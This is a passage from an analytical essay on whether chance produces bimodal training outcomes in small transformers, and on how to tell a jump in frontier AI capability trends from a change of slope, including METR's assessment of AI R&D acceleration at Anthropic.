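That exclusion could exaggerate the gap, because the same small change in a model usually moves a middling score more than one near 0 or 100. But it can't fully explain the gap, since scores in the middle could also be stable. When the training sentences had fewer than five different grammatical structures, runs were stable without adopting either rule.

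Qin and colleagues also note that earlier researchers concluded that transformers favour the simpler rule, and that later work attributed this result to too little training. In those experiments, at least, the models that failed needed more time to learn. The 2026 version of Zhao and colleagues' study uses the same task with 80 seeds and again finds that chance can make the scaling curve smooth or sudden.

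A cluster can consist of runs that have stopped at a stage others pass through. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to judge strings of brackets. All of them were at least 99 per cent accurate on familiar kinds of string. On unfamiliar kinds, most either counted the brackets or checked that they were properly nested, while a small third group relied only on the first bracket.

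The 270 models came from 15 runs of each of 18 designs, so differences between designs explain part of the clustering. The third group came only from one-layer networks trained without weight decay, a form of regularisation. Other networks of this kind often had similar scores for a while before settling on counting. Li and colleagues suggest that the first-bracket rule is left over from early training. The rule could be temporary in some runs and permanent in others, and these cases would look the same in the final histogram.

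### Does this apply to frontier models?

Ordinary benchmarks show much less variation between seeds. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) reports on Pythia models trained from scratch with ten seeds at each of five sizes. Accuracy was generally consistent, and only two of the 50 runs were outliers, meaning they were more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. This rule would miss an even split into high and low scores, because every run would be about one standard deviation from the average, but such a split would also have made accuracy vary widely between runs.

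Yet *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* found that some of the smaller Pythia models never succeeded at a simple repetition task, while all ten runs succeeded at both 160 million and 410 million weights. The two findings are compatible because a benchmark can average over many skills. Suppose a test covers 100 skills and each run has an independent 50 per cent chance of learning each one. About half the runs will learn any given skill, but the total scores will form a single peak around 50 per cent, with a standard deviation of 5 points. Consistent benchmark scores therefore don't rule out large differences between runs in particular abilities. van der Wal and colleagues also found only moderate agreement between seeds on individual answers.

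Some splits between runs are unrelated to any particular ability. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), five of eight runs of a language model reached a perplexity between 19.0 and 19.7, while the other three ended at 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5. Those three were worse language models overall, and their scores were too far apart to form a second peak.

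There is little evidence from larger models. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that benchmark accuracy varied greatly across eight seeds for models with 1.3 billion weights, even when the order of the training data stayed the same. But perplexity and scores on one common-sense test were fairly stable, and eight runs are too few to establish two peaks. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three runs with 3 billion weights had average scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5. If one run in five failed, all three runs would still succeed about half the time.

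*Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) used ten models with 7 billion weights, each trained from scratch on 210 billion tokens and saved at 21 checkpoints. That is large enough to look for splits in many separate abilities, but van der Wal and colleagues noted in 2025 that the models were not publicly available.

The partly retrained Qwen models don't fill this gap. Every run started with the same pretrained weights in most of the network, so the experiment doesn't capture the effect of chance in the original training. It also had to remove an ability the model already had, and relearning an answer format may be quite different from acquiring a new skill during pretraining. The results make it plausible that chance determines when some abilities appear in frontier models, especially those that a model of a given size can only just learn. They don't give the success rate for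 any of those abilities, and Zhao and colleagues call for tests with models pretrained from scratch.

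## Following a capability through training

A final score can't show whether a run was stuck or merely late, but checkpoints can show when each run acquired an ability. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues tracked this in the Pythia language models, using ten seeds at each of five sizes. Each run has 154 checkpoints, 11 from the first 512 steps and the rest 1,000 steps apart until training ends at step 143,000.

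In the main test, the model saw the numbers 1 to 9, then 1 to 8, and had to continue with 9. Baherwani and colleagues counted the ability as present if 9 was the model's most probable next token. The training step at which the ability appeared varied from seed to seed and was earlier on average in larger models. The pattern was similar for three other tasks: completing a repeated word, continuing a numbered list, and working out which of two named people a sentence should end with. A snapshot at any one step therefore mixes runs that have gained the ability with runs that haven't.

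The scoring rule's sharp threshold doesn't explain the jump, because the probability of the correct token also stayed very low and then shot up between one checkpoint and the next. Neighbouring checkpoints are about two billion tokens apart, so "abrupt" here means within 0.7 per cent of the training run. Different prompts for the same task switched at different steps within a single run, so a benchmark that averages many prompts would rise more smoothly.

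To find out what had changed, Baherwani and colleagues compared the first checkpoint that had the ability with the one just before it. They ran the earlier model on the prompt but replaced one head's attention pattern with the later model's, and repeated this for every head. Replacing the patterns of the 16 most helpful heads together recovered most of the difference between the two checkpoints. Some improvement was certain because they had chosen those heads for their effect on the same prompt, but the recovery didn't have to be this large. The earlier model evidently lacked only the right attention patterns, which the rest of its network could already use.

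This resembles a perturbation test, but the replacement lasts for a single prompt and leaves the weights unchanged. A true perturbation test would require building the pattern into the weights, resuming training and checking whether the ability survived. Baherwani and colleagues came closer with small transformers trained on artificial sequences. On the longest sequences, models made no progress in 10,000 steps, but learned almost immediately when the researchers biased every attention head towards the correct pattern. Because the bias was part of the attention calculation, it acted like a change in the driver rather than a one-time perturbation.

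### Peaks made by speed

The formula that links peaks to stable states, p(x) ∝ exp(−2U(x)/s²), holds because in the long run as many systems cross any point upwards as downwards. Training lacks this balance because most runs start without an ability and move towards having it. Training also doesn't settle as a forest might, because the learning rate changes throughout and the run ends on a schedule, whether or not the model has stopped improving.

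Abilities can also decline during training. Van der Wal and colleagues found that benchmark accuracy fell between steps 10,000 and 100,000 in all but the largest of their Pythia models, and *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) describes networks that lose their ability to generalise long after grokking. Baherwani and colleagues used binary search to find the checkpoint where each ability appeared. This method needs about eight checkpoints instead of 154, but it can return the wrong one if an ability comes and goes. They checked that this didn't happen in their tasks.

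A different formula applies to runs that all move the same way. Suppose that researchers start many identical runs at evenly staggered times and then score all of them at one moment. If a run passes through a score x at speed v(x), it takes a time of dx/v(x) to cross a narrow range of width dx. The number of runs found in that range is proportional to the time each one spends there, so

p(x) ∝ 1/v(x)

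Evenly spaced checkpoints from a single run give the same distribution. Runs that start together but begin to improve at different times also give it, if those times are spread evenly over a period longer than the improvement takes.

Logistic growth is a simple case:

dx/dt = rx(1 − x)

Here x is the score and r sets the pace. The score rises slowly at first, fastest at 50 per cent, and slowly again near 100. The time it takes to go from x₁ to x₂ is

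(1/r) [ln(x₂/(1 − x₂)) − ln(x₁/(1 − x₁))]

A run takes 9.19/r to go from 1 to 99 per cent, and 2.77/r to go from 20 to 80 per cent. It therefore spends only 30 per cent of its time in the middle range, which makes up 61 per cent of the distance. It spends 35 per cent below that range and 35 per cent above it. A histogram of staggered runs between 1 and 99 per cent is 25 times as high at either end as in the middle.

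The equation has only one stable state, at 100 per cent, although the two peaks look like strong evidence of two. Zero is an unstable equilibrium, and any score above it keeps rising, so there is no threshold to cross. Potential analysis would turn the histogram into a landscape with a hilltop at 50 per cent, wrongly implying an unstable equilibrium where the runs move fastest.

The two peaks also depend on the scale. The log odds of a correct answer, ln(x/(1 − x)), rise at a constant rate r, so a histogram of log odds would be flat. Changing the scale does not change a run's direction, which is one reason to prefer measurements of change.

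Some theory supports growth of this kind in transformers. *Focus and Dilution* (2026) analyses attention layers that start with very small weights. Training stays near a saddle and then leaves it abruptly, after a time that grows with the logarithm of one over the size of the starting weights. Logistic growth has the same logarithmic delay. Making the starting value a thousand times smaller delays the rise by 6.9/r, because the ability must first grow a thousandfold to make up the difference. Chance differences in the starting weights could therefore make the ability appear at different times in different runs, even if nothing random happened afterwards. The ability would be growing throughout the wait, but would still be too small to affect the score.

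### Response curves for checkpoints

A response curve can tell this kind of growth from bistability. For checkpoints, a researcher takes every pair a fixed number of steps apart, sorts the pairs by their first score and averages the change to the second. The table compares three cases:

- Under logistic growth, the odds of a correct answer double in each interval.
- Under random switching, a run stays at 5 per cent until it jumps to 95, with a 5 per cent chance of jumping in each interval.
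- With two stable states, the change in each interval is x(1 − x)(x − 0.3), so scores below 30 per cent fall towards zero and scores above it rise towards 100.

| Present score | Logistic growth (points) | Random switching (points) | Two stable states (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | +4.5 | +4.5 | −1.2 |
| 20% | +13.3 | No runs | −1.6 |
| 50% | +16.7 | No runs | +5.0 |
| 80% | +8.9 | No runs | +8.0 |
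| 95% | +2.4 | 0 | +3.1 |

At a score of 5 per cent, logistic growth and random switching have the same average change. In a group of 20 runs, logistic growth raises every score by 4.5 points, while random switching typically raises one score by 90 points and leaves the others unchanged. Every change is therefore worth plotting, as well as the average.

Random switching is harder to tell from bistability. If the low state is stable, a run can leave it only when noise pushes it over the threshold, and these escapes happen at a nearly constant rate. Most runs then stay close to zero, and few are seen just below the threshold, where the response curve would be most informative.

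Researchers could get around this by copying a checkpoint from shortly before the ability appears and continuing to train many copies, each with the data in a different order. The copies should all acquire the ability at nearly the same step if growth is logistic, but at widely different steps if the switch is random. Researchers could then give some copies a little of the ability and see whether they lose it, which would test whether the low state is stable. No published study appears to have done this with a language model.

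### How regular are the waits?

Waiting times provide a simpler test. If an ability arrives at a constant rate from the start of training, the standard deviation of the waiting times equals their average, and the longest of 30 waits is typically more than 100 times the shortest. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each attention head searches for useful patterns independently, which could produce a constant rate. Doubling the number of heads would then halve the average wait. Ten seeds per size, some of which never succeed, give only a rough estimate of the distribution.

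In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language, varying only the seed. The ability studied was *induction*, in which a model finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that the token that followed it then will come next. The models acquired it between steps 5,650 and 7,400, so the slowest took only 1.31 times as long as the fastest. Scoring all 30 models at step 6,500 would have shown some with the ability and some without, but all of them had it 900 steps later.

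Howe's measurements inside the networks make it unlikely that these waits consist of about 5,000 steps in which nothing can happen, followed by a random delay. Induction depends on an attention head that links each token to the previous one, and this head formed first. The ability followed 825 to 1,125 steps later, with a median of 975. If it had arrived at random, at a constant rate and after an average of 975 steps, only about 11 per cent of runs would fall in that range. The runs also gained the ability in nearly the same order as they formed the head, with a rank correlation of 0.977.

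Howe found that the gap between the two events depended on the training settings, and that halving the learning rate made it 2.27 times as long. But across 80 runs with various settings and two kinds of artificial language, the early sign appeared at a median of 84 per cent of the time the ability took to appear, with a range of 74 to 90 per cent. Logistic growth behaves similarly if only r varies. For example, a score that starts at one in a million always reaches 10 per cent at 84 per cent of the time it takes to reach 50 per cent, though a different starting value would give a different fraction. The runs therefore look more like one process at different speeds than a series of lucky accidents.

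This is good evidence against constant-rate switching, but only for one ability in very small networks. It also shows that a score alone may not fully describe a run's state. In OLMo-2, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, Howe found the early head already present after a billion tokens, when the model showed no sign of induction. Two models can both score zero when one is close to acquiring the ability and the other is far from it, and a response curve based on scores would average them together.

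### Sparse checkpoints and noisy scores

Widely spaced checkpoints make gradual growth look like random switching. Suppose a score grows logistically and its odds rise a thousandfold between one checkpoint and the next. The score then takes only 0.4 of a checkpoint interval to rise from 20 to 80 per cent, so six runs in ten have no checkpoint in that range. The data consist mostly of low and high scores, with sudden jumps between them.

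The spacing between checkpoints can also hide differences between seeds. Howe examined five published Pythia runs and found that induction appeared in all of them at the same checkpoint, after about 2.1 billion tokens. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes earlier work that found a similar change in every transformer with more than one layer, at around 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. The Pythia checkpoint is from step 1,000 and the previous one is from step 512, so arrival times could differ by a factor of nearly two without anyone noticing. The spread among Howe's own 30 seeds would easily fit in that gap.

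Unevenly spaced checkpoints also distort histograms. The 11 earliest Pythia checkpoints make up 7 per cent of the total but cover less than half a per cent of training. Pooling all 154 without weighting them would exaggerate the peak at the score of an untrained model.

Noisy scores cause regression to the mean, as in the Sahel data, but with checkpoints this can produce a false threshold. Suppose each run has a true accuracy of 5 per cent until it jumps to 95 per cent, with a 1 per cent chance of jumping in each interval, and the test has 100 questions. A run that scores 9 per cent has almost certainly scored above its true accuracy by chance. Its next score will be 5.9 per cent on average, a fall of about 3 points. A run that scores 91 per cent has probably scored below its true accuracy by chance, and will gain about 4 points on average. The response curve is therefore negative just above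 the low cluster and positive just below the high one, which is the shape that bistability requires.

AI researchers can retest a saved checkpoint whenever they like, an option ecologists mostly lack. They can split the questions in half, sort the checkpoints by their scores on one half, and measure the change on the other. Luck on the first half then doesn't affect the measured change. They should also draw separate curves for early and late training, since the learning rate differs.

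### Reversing the driver

If a network has two stable states, raising and then lowering a driver should reveal hysteresis. The strongest evidence of this comes from Ersoy and Wiesner, who used a linear network with only 170 weights. In their equations, the state that lacks a feature remains stable at any regularisation strength above zero, so lowering the strength is not enough to make the network learn the feature. Training noise has to move the network out of that state.

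To test this account, Ersoy and Wiesner measured the wait at five learning rates, with 50 seeds at each. A lower learning rate means less noise. If the network has to cross a barrier, the logarithm of the wait should rise in a straight line with one over the learning rate, and a straight line fitted their averages with an R² of 0.991. The fit is not decisive, because a straight line would still fit those five points with an R² of 0.91 if a lower learning rate simply slowed everything down in proportion. The barrier estimated from the slope was also about 50 times as high as the one calculated from the equations. Ersoy and Wiesner attribute this to the network's many dimensions, but in the formula they use, those corrections move the line up or down without changing its slope. The deliberately trapped runs are better evidence than the fitted line.

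In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) reversed a different driver, the amount of training data. They first trained one-layer transformers on all sums modulo 113, where only the remainder after division by 113 counts, until the networks generalised perfectly. They then continued training on a subset of the sums. When the subset was below a critical size, accuracy on the remaining sums collapsed to nearly zero. They call this "ungrokking" and explain it as a shift from a general method to memorised answers, which require smaller network weights when there are few of them to store.

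Ungrokking shows that the ability is reversible, but hysteresis requires the ability to appear at a different dataset size from the one at which it is lost. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks from scratch near the critical size, with ten seeds at each of 20 sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 examples. Many failed to generalise, but this may not mean that the threshold is higher when training from scratch, because the time needed to grok rises extremely fast as the data shrink. They would expect many of the failures to have generalised at least partly with more training. At least six runs ended with middling accuracy, and others stayed there for millions of epochs, which fits a steep but continuous response better than a tipping point. Varma and colleagues also describe ungrokking as a much faster way to find where a network trained from scratch would end up, which assumes that there is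 no hysteresis.

One direct test gave a negative result. *Unsupervised neural-implicit laser absorption tomography for quantitative imaging of unsteady flames* (2025) trained networks to reconstruct flames from laser measurements, some with very weak regularisation and others with strong regularisation. Halfway through, it switched both groups to the same intermediate strength. With ten networks in each condition, both groups quickly joined the path of networks that had used the intermediate strength throughout. The design is sound because it approaches one value of the driver, regularisation strength, from both sides, but fitting an image is very different from acquiring an ability.

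A gap between the two directions can also come from delay. Yang (2026), in *Feature Lottery?*, studied a clustering model whose clusters separate once a precision setting passes a critical value. On artificial data, the clusters separated only at about 1.3 times that value as the setting rose, but the model followed the predicted curve to within 4 per cent as it fell. The clusters separate late because the difference between them has to grow from almost nothing. The gap resembles hysteresis, but the merged and separated states never coexist in Yang's equation, since the merged state is stable only below the critical value and the separated states exist only above it.

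Many other studies vary a driver without reversing it. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) maps the border between memorising and grokking with 1,890 small transformers, one for each combination of 42 learning rates and 45 strengths of weight decay. *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026) compares five strengths of weight decay. Networks that learned two tasks took about 98,000 steps to grok at a strength of 0.1 and about 28,000 to 45,000 steps at 0.2 to 0.3. They never grokked without weight decay. Like the ecological experiments that set the driver separately for each unit, these sweeps can't reveal hysteresis.

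Even the border in such a map may partly reflect when the researchers stopped training. Across six strengths of weight decay, Yang found that the wait before grokking was proportional to the strength raised to the power −1.23, so a tenfold cut in strength makes the wait 17 times as long. If the strength is low enough, researchers will stop training a network before it groks and classify it as one that memorises. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) treats the overall size of the weights as the driver, but it again measures the length of the delay. A driver can greatly change the delay without creating or removing a stable state.

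For language models, the closest thing to a hysteresis test is still Pollanen's comparison of two training paths that end at the same setting. No published study appears to have raised and lowered a driver in small steps on one language model, waiting at each step for an ability to settle. Howe's small transformers would be a practical place to start, since a single consumer graphics card was enough to train them. The driver could be the amount of repetition in the training text, because none of the ten networks trained without repetition acquired induction. Researchers would take one network with induction and one without, and train both at a series of repetition levels with a constant learning rate. If there is hysteresis, the two networks will stay different over some range of levels, however long they are trained.

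### Looking for critical slowing down

Critical slowing down is a weakening of a stable state's recovery from disturbances, so it can occur before an ability arrives only if the low state is stable. Under logistic growth with rate r, a small push that doubles the odds of a correct answer never fades, and the ability arrives 0.69/r earlier, whereas a stable low state would recover from the same push. Researchers could apply such a push by moving a checkpoint's weights slightly towards a later checkpoint's and then resuming training. No published study appears to have measured recovery times this way in a language model.

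*Emergent Slow Thinking in LLMs as Inverse Tree Freezing* (2025) reports that a language model's accuracy on individual problems jumped during training, and that the variance in the length of its solutions peaked at the same time. The paper interprets the peak as a hallmark of a phase transition. But a gradual change from one method to another would also produce a peak if the methods differ in length. If the old method takes 200 tokens and the new one 600, the standard deviation of the length rises from 120 tokens when the model uses the new method 10% of the time to 200 at 50%, then falls back to 120 at 90%.

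Pollanen tested Mistral, a model with 7 billion weights, and found that differences between seeds were largest at a setting just below the range where it did best on logic questions. The standard deviation at that setting was about 0.13 across five seeds. But in the main series of runs, the logic score was 0.16, −0.06 and 0.04 at three neighbouring settings, so the supposed boundary is hard to tell from ordinary variation. Two other models of the same size showed no sharp change in logic scores.

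The simultaneous breaks in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* came from a model with 3.6 million weights learning to write Shakespeare one character at a time. The loss showed no transition. The measures that did show one were all computed from the same generated words, so they are not independent evidence. They show that the model's output changed quickly, but not that its earlier state was ever stable.

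The term "critical slowing down" can also be misleading. *The critical slowing down in training diffusion models* (2026) concerns models that learn to generate data by removing noise. Their training slows down because the data come from a physical system at its own critical point, so the slowdown is not a sign that the model is about to acquire a new ability.

Other early signs may be useful for forecasting, even if they don't measure stability. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) tracked a measure of curvature in networks learning to translate simple commands into actions. In all 11 runs with a detectable rise in this measure, the rise came before grokking. At the slowest learning rate, it came only 2.6 per cent of the way to grokking, so it gave little indication that grokking was close. Only one of the 13 runs failed to grok, which is too few to estimate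 how often the signal would be a false alarm.

Howe dealt with this by training networks that could not acquire induction, either because their data contained no repetition or because they had only one layer. In the first artificial language, none of the ten networks trained without repetition formed the early attention head. In a second language, where looking at the previous token helped with other predictions, all ten formed it, and each was a false alarm because the network could not acquire induction. Requiring a slight improvement in behaviour at the same checkpoint removed these false alarms.

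## Changes of pace across successive frontier models

Researchers can observe the development of AI as a whole only once, unlike the training of a small network, which they can repeat thirty times. Each new frontier model (one of the most capable at its release) adds a point to a single history. The state is the best capability so far, and the driver is a mixture of computing power, money, staff and research ideas, which have mostly grown together. With no other histories to compare, researchers have to rely mainly on breaks in the trend.

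### A jump or a change of slope

A trend can break in its level or in its slope. Suppose a capability index rises by 10 points a year. After a one-time jump of 5 points, it stays half a year ahead of its old path. If the pace doubles instead, the index is half a year ahead after six months and two years ahead after two years. The score of a single new model at the six-month mark can't show which happened.

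Analysts usually look for a change of slope with a two-piece linear fit:

y = a + bt + c × max(0, t − T)

Here y is the index, t is the date and T is the breakpoint. The slope is b before T and b + c after it. For each possible T, a computer finds the a, b and c that minimize the sum of squared errors, and the analyst keeps the T with the smallest sum. The two lines always meet at T, so this formula can't represent a jump.

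Epoch AI applied a two-piece linear fit to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which uses Ho and colleagues' method to put models on one scale, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The fit used the 17 models that set records, out of 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025. The best breakpoint was 8 April 2024. The index rose 8.3 points per year before that date and 15.5 points per year after it. The two-piece fit had a lower BIC than a single straight line (47.0 against 50.4), as it did in about 80 per cent of resampled data sets. The 90 per cent intervals were 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio of the slopes and March 2023 to August 2024 for the breakpoint.

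The pace probably increased, but the early data are limited. GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, with an uncertainty range from 115 to 133. The next model to set a record, Claude 3 Opus, came almost a year later and scored only 0.8 points higher.

Epoch AI found a similar break in the *time horizon*, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve to a model's success rate against the logarithm of the time each task takes them. The model's horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. According to Epoch AI, the longest horizon achieved by any model began growing about 40 per cent faster in October 2024.

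Ho and colleagues had also tested their method on simulated data with a known pace of progress, and found that it could detect a rapid acceleration. Such tests are useful because nobody knows a real model's true capability. But a method that finds real breaks can also find one where progress speeds up gradually. If the pace of an index rises steadily from 6 to 18 points a year over four years, the best two-piece linear fit to evenly spaced data puts a break exactly in the middle, with slopes of 9 and 15. The fit is never more than one point from the true curve, so it would be hard to tell them apart with 17 uncertain scores. Epoch AI acknowledges that it didn't compare its fit with smooth exponential growth.

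Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. The analysts fitted each curve to the early data, checked its predictions for the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. They used four measures of capability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks.

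The first three accelerated. Two separate lines described them best, one for *reasoning models* and one for other models. Reasoning models write out long intermediate steps before they answer, and developers train them largely by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. Reasoning models showed a one-time jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so the analysis supports an acceleration but doesn't establish its shape.

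A jump may also explain why the first analysis put the break so early. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, came out in September 2024, after the end of the 90 per cent interval for the ECI breakpoint. But if the index jumped by 3 points that month and its slope rose from 8.3 to 15.5, the later line, extended backwards, would meet the earlier line about five months before the jump, in April 2024. A formula that doesn't allow jumps would therefore tend to put the break too early.

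WeirdML showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each task and can't use outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on such conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, which is too little to rule out a break in the trend.

### One model above the line

Anthropic faced the same ambiguity when it analysed Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model in a new class larger than its Opus models. On AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI that includes internal benchmarks, Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above a trend of 13.6 points a year, which put it roughly five months ahead. Anthropic estimated that the slope had increased by a factor of 1.86 to 4.3, depending on where it put the breakpoint.

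A single high score at the end of a straight line is enough to produce a range like this. If the last model is 5.8 points above the trend, the slope after the break depends on how recently the break occurred:

| Break before the last model | Slope after the break (points a year) | Ratio to the old slope |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 25.2 | 1.9 |
| 3 months | 36.8 | 2.7 |
| 7 weeks | 56.7 | 4.2 |

All three rows describe the same two facts, an old trend and one model above it. Scores from later models are needed to tell whether the extra 5.8 points were a jump or the start of a steeper trend. Claude Opus 4.7 was back near the old trend, which seems to favour a jump, but it was not in the same class as Mythos Preview, so its score could reflect a smaller model rather than a return to the old pace.

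### METR's investigation of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) added scores for unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the investigation. METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about 15 employees, and examined data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. They estimated that AECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, they judged that the pace of improvement had doubled on well-specified tasks, though they would not be surprised by a factor near 1.3 or 3.

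Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

The unreleased models help distinguish a jump from a change of slope. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that a single step at Mythos with no change of pace could fit the public models alone, but argues that the internal models rule this out. Adding recent models raised the estimated ratio from about 1.7 to 1.9. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits well. A doubling of pace and a jump with a smaller acceleration both fit the recent scores, but they give different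 forecasts.

Unreleased models also show that a release date is a poor measure of when a capability first existed. Lifland (2026) points out in *Seth Lifland's Shortform* that Anthropic had an internal model with an AECI of 186.3 in early December 2026, when its best public model scored 179.4. At dprkay's recent rate of about 29 points a year, the internal model was nearly three months ahead. A company that starts releasing its models sooner will seem to speed up even if its research continues at the same pace.

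METR also had data on research inputs. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI assistance, with other factors more important in late 2025.

Readers can't check the attribution to AI because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. One of the eleven Anthropic researchers quoted in the report favoured a "non-AI factor" that the company redacted, and dprkay notes that two of them mentioned hiring as one of the biggest factors.

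The size of the acceleration matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the earlier pace, if AI is plausibly the cause. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's own leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold. METR's estimates are too uncertain to establish reliably whether the true factor is above or below 2.

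### Does progress speed up because models are more capable?

If AI helps researchers build better AI, the rate of progress depends on how capable AI already is, much as a forest's growth depends on its existing tree cover when trees protect one another from fire. On the ECI, the frontier did gain points faster at higher scores, at about 8 a year below a score of about 127 and about 15 a year above it. But there is only one history to study, and capability rose with time throughout it, so faster growth at higher scores looks the same as faster growth at later dates.

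Consider two equations for a capability x that starts at 1:

dx/dt = 0.5x

dx/dt = 0.5e^(0.5t)

Growth depends on capability in the first equation and only on the date in the second, perhaps because budgets are rising. Both equations give the same path, x = e^(0.5t), so a perfect record of every model would not distinguish them, but a perturbation would. If someone added 1 unit of capability at the start, the lead over the original path after two years would be 2.7 units under the first equation and still 1 unit under the second.

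Mythos Preview could serve as a rough perturbation because it raised the capability available inside Anthropic quite suddenly. dprkay found a steeper slope after the jump, which is what feedback would produce. But the company chose when to train a larger model, and other inputs may have changed at the same time. The timing is also hard to interpret, since a better research assistant affects scores only after people learn to use it and train new models with its help. When dprkay allowed ten weeks for this, the slope ratio barely changed, from 1.63 to 1.69.

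Feedback can also work through revenue, because more capable models attract customers, whose payments buy more computing power for the next models. Growth then depends on the state even if AI does no research. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* estimates that the revenue of frontier AI companies (excluding Google's Gemini) grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. METR's finding on compute is evidence against revenue feedback as the explanation for the recent change at Anthropic, but not for the field as a whole.

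A more direct approach is to study how AI affects researchers' work. METR ran trials in which developers worked with and without AI tools. In the first, from early 2025, the tools slowed experienced developers by 20 per cent. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR's second trial became unreliable because many developers refused to work without AI. Those who expect the most help are probably the most likely to refuse, so the trial would underestimate the benefit. Surveys avoid this problem but depend on people's guesses. METR (2026) concluded in a May review that Anthropic's survey of its own staff provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions were coarse.

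*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) works backwards from METR's result to estimate how much help researchers must be getting. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Progress in capability comes from computing power and better algorithms. If each normally contributes half of the progress and only algorithms speed up, they must improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. If algorithms normally contribute two thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast.

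Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experimental compute matter equally, so if compute is fixed, algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour. Making algorithms improve two to three times as fast then requires four to nine times as much labour. More labour is needed as the easy ideas run out, and Cotra roughly estimates that today's requirement is tenfold. Informal reports from Anthropic's staff suggest about twelvefold. Although the two figures are close, the calculation can't be evidence that AI caused the acceleration, because it assumes that AI did.

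Data from OpenAI point the other way, according to *Grendel1209's Shortform* (Grendel1209, 2026). Researchers there greatly increased their use of AI coding tools after July 2026, and the lines of code per contributor rose about eightfold, but the number of experiments per researcher almost levelled off. Grendel1209 argues that if AI is the cause of Anthropic's acceleration, a company with models nearly as good should show a similar one. The comparison is fair, but the number of experiments may be the wrong measure, because when computing power is the limit, better assistants should lead to better experiments rather than more of them.

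Even a proven effect would not settle whether progress will keep accelerating. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) divides the feedback loop into three links: better models provide more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better models. Davidson thinks METR's report provides strong evidence for the first link, weaker evidence for the second, and only a little for the third. The evidence for the second is weaker because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still hold research back later.

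The pace of AI progress depends on research labour, compute and how hard new ideas are to find. Suppose that doubling the quality of AI software provides four times as much research labour but only doubles research effort, because compute is fixed. If new ideas have become harder to find, so that keeping up the old pace takes 1.5 times the effort, the pace rises by a third. If it takes three times the effort, the pace falls by a third despite the extra labour.

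Progress that speeds up as capability rises also doesn't imply a tipping point, and nothing in the ECI suggests a threshold below which AI capabilities would have declined.

### A new training method

Reasoning models are a simpler explanation for the acceleration in 2024. AI could do little of the research then, but developers had found a method that produced large gains on problems with checkable answers. A new method can make progress faster for years even if AI does nothing to speed up the research.

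nostalgebraist, writing in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running page of comments, extended this explanation to Anthropic in November 2026. When nostalgebraist separated the companies, the 2024 acceleration turned out to be mainly OpenAI's. Anthropic's pace roughly doubled only in late 2025. If each company's pace doubled once, the later change could be the same effect of reasoning training, arriving at Anthropic a year later. People who attribute it to AI research assistants would then need to explain why OpenAI's very similar change came before such assistants were useful.

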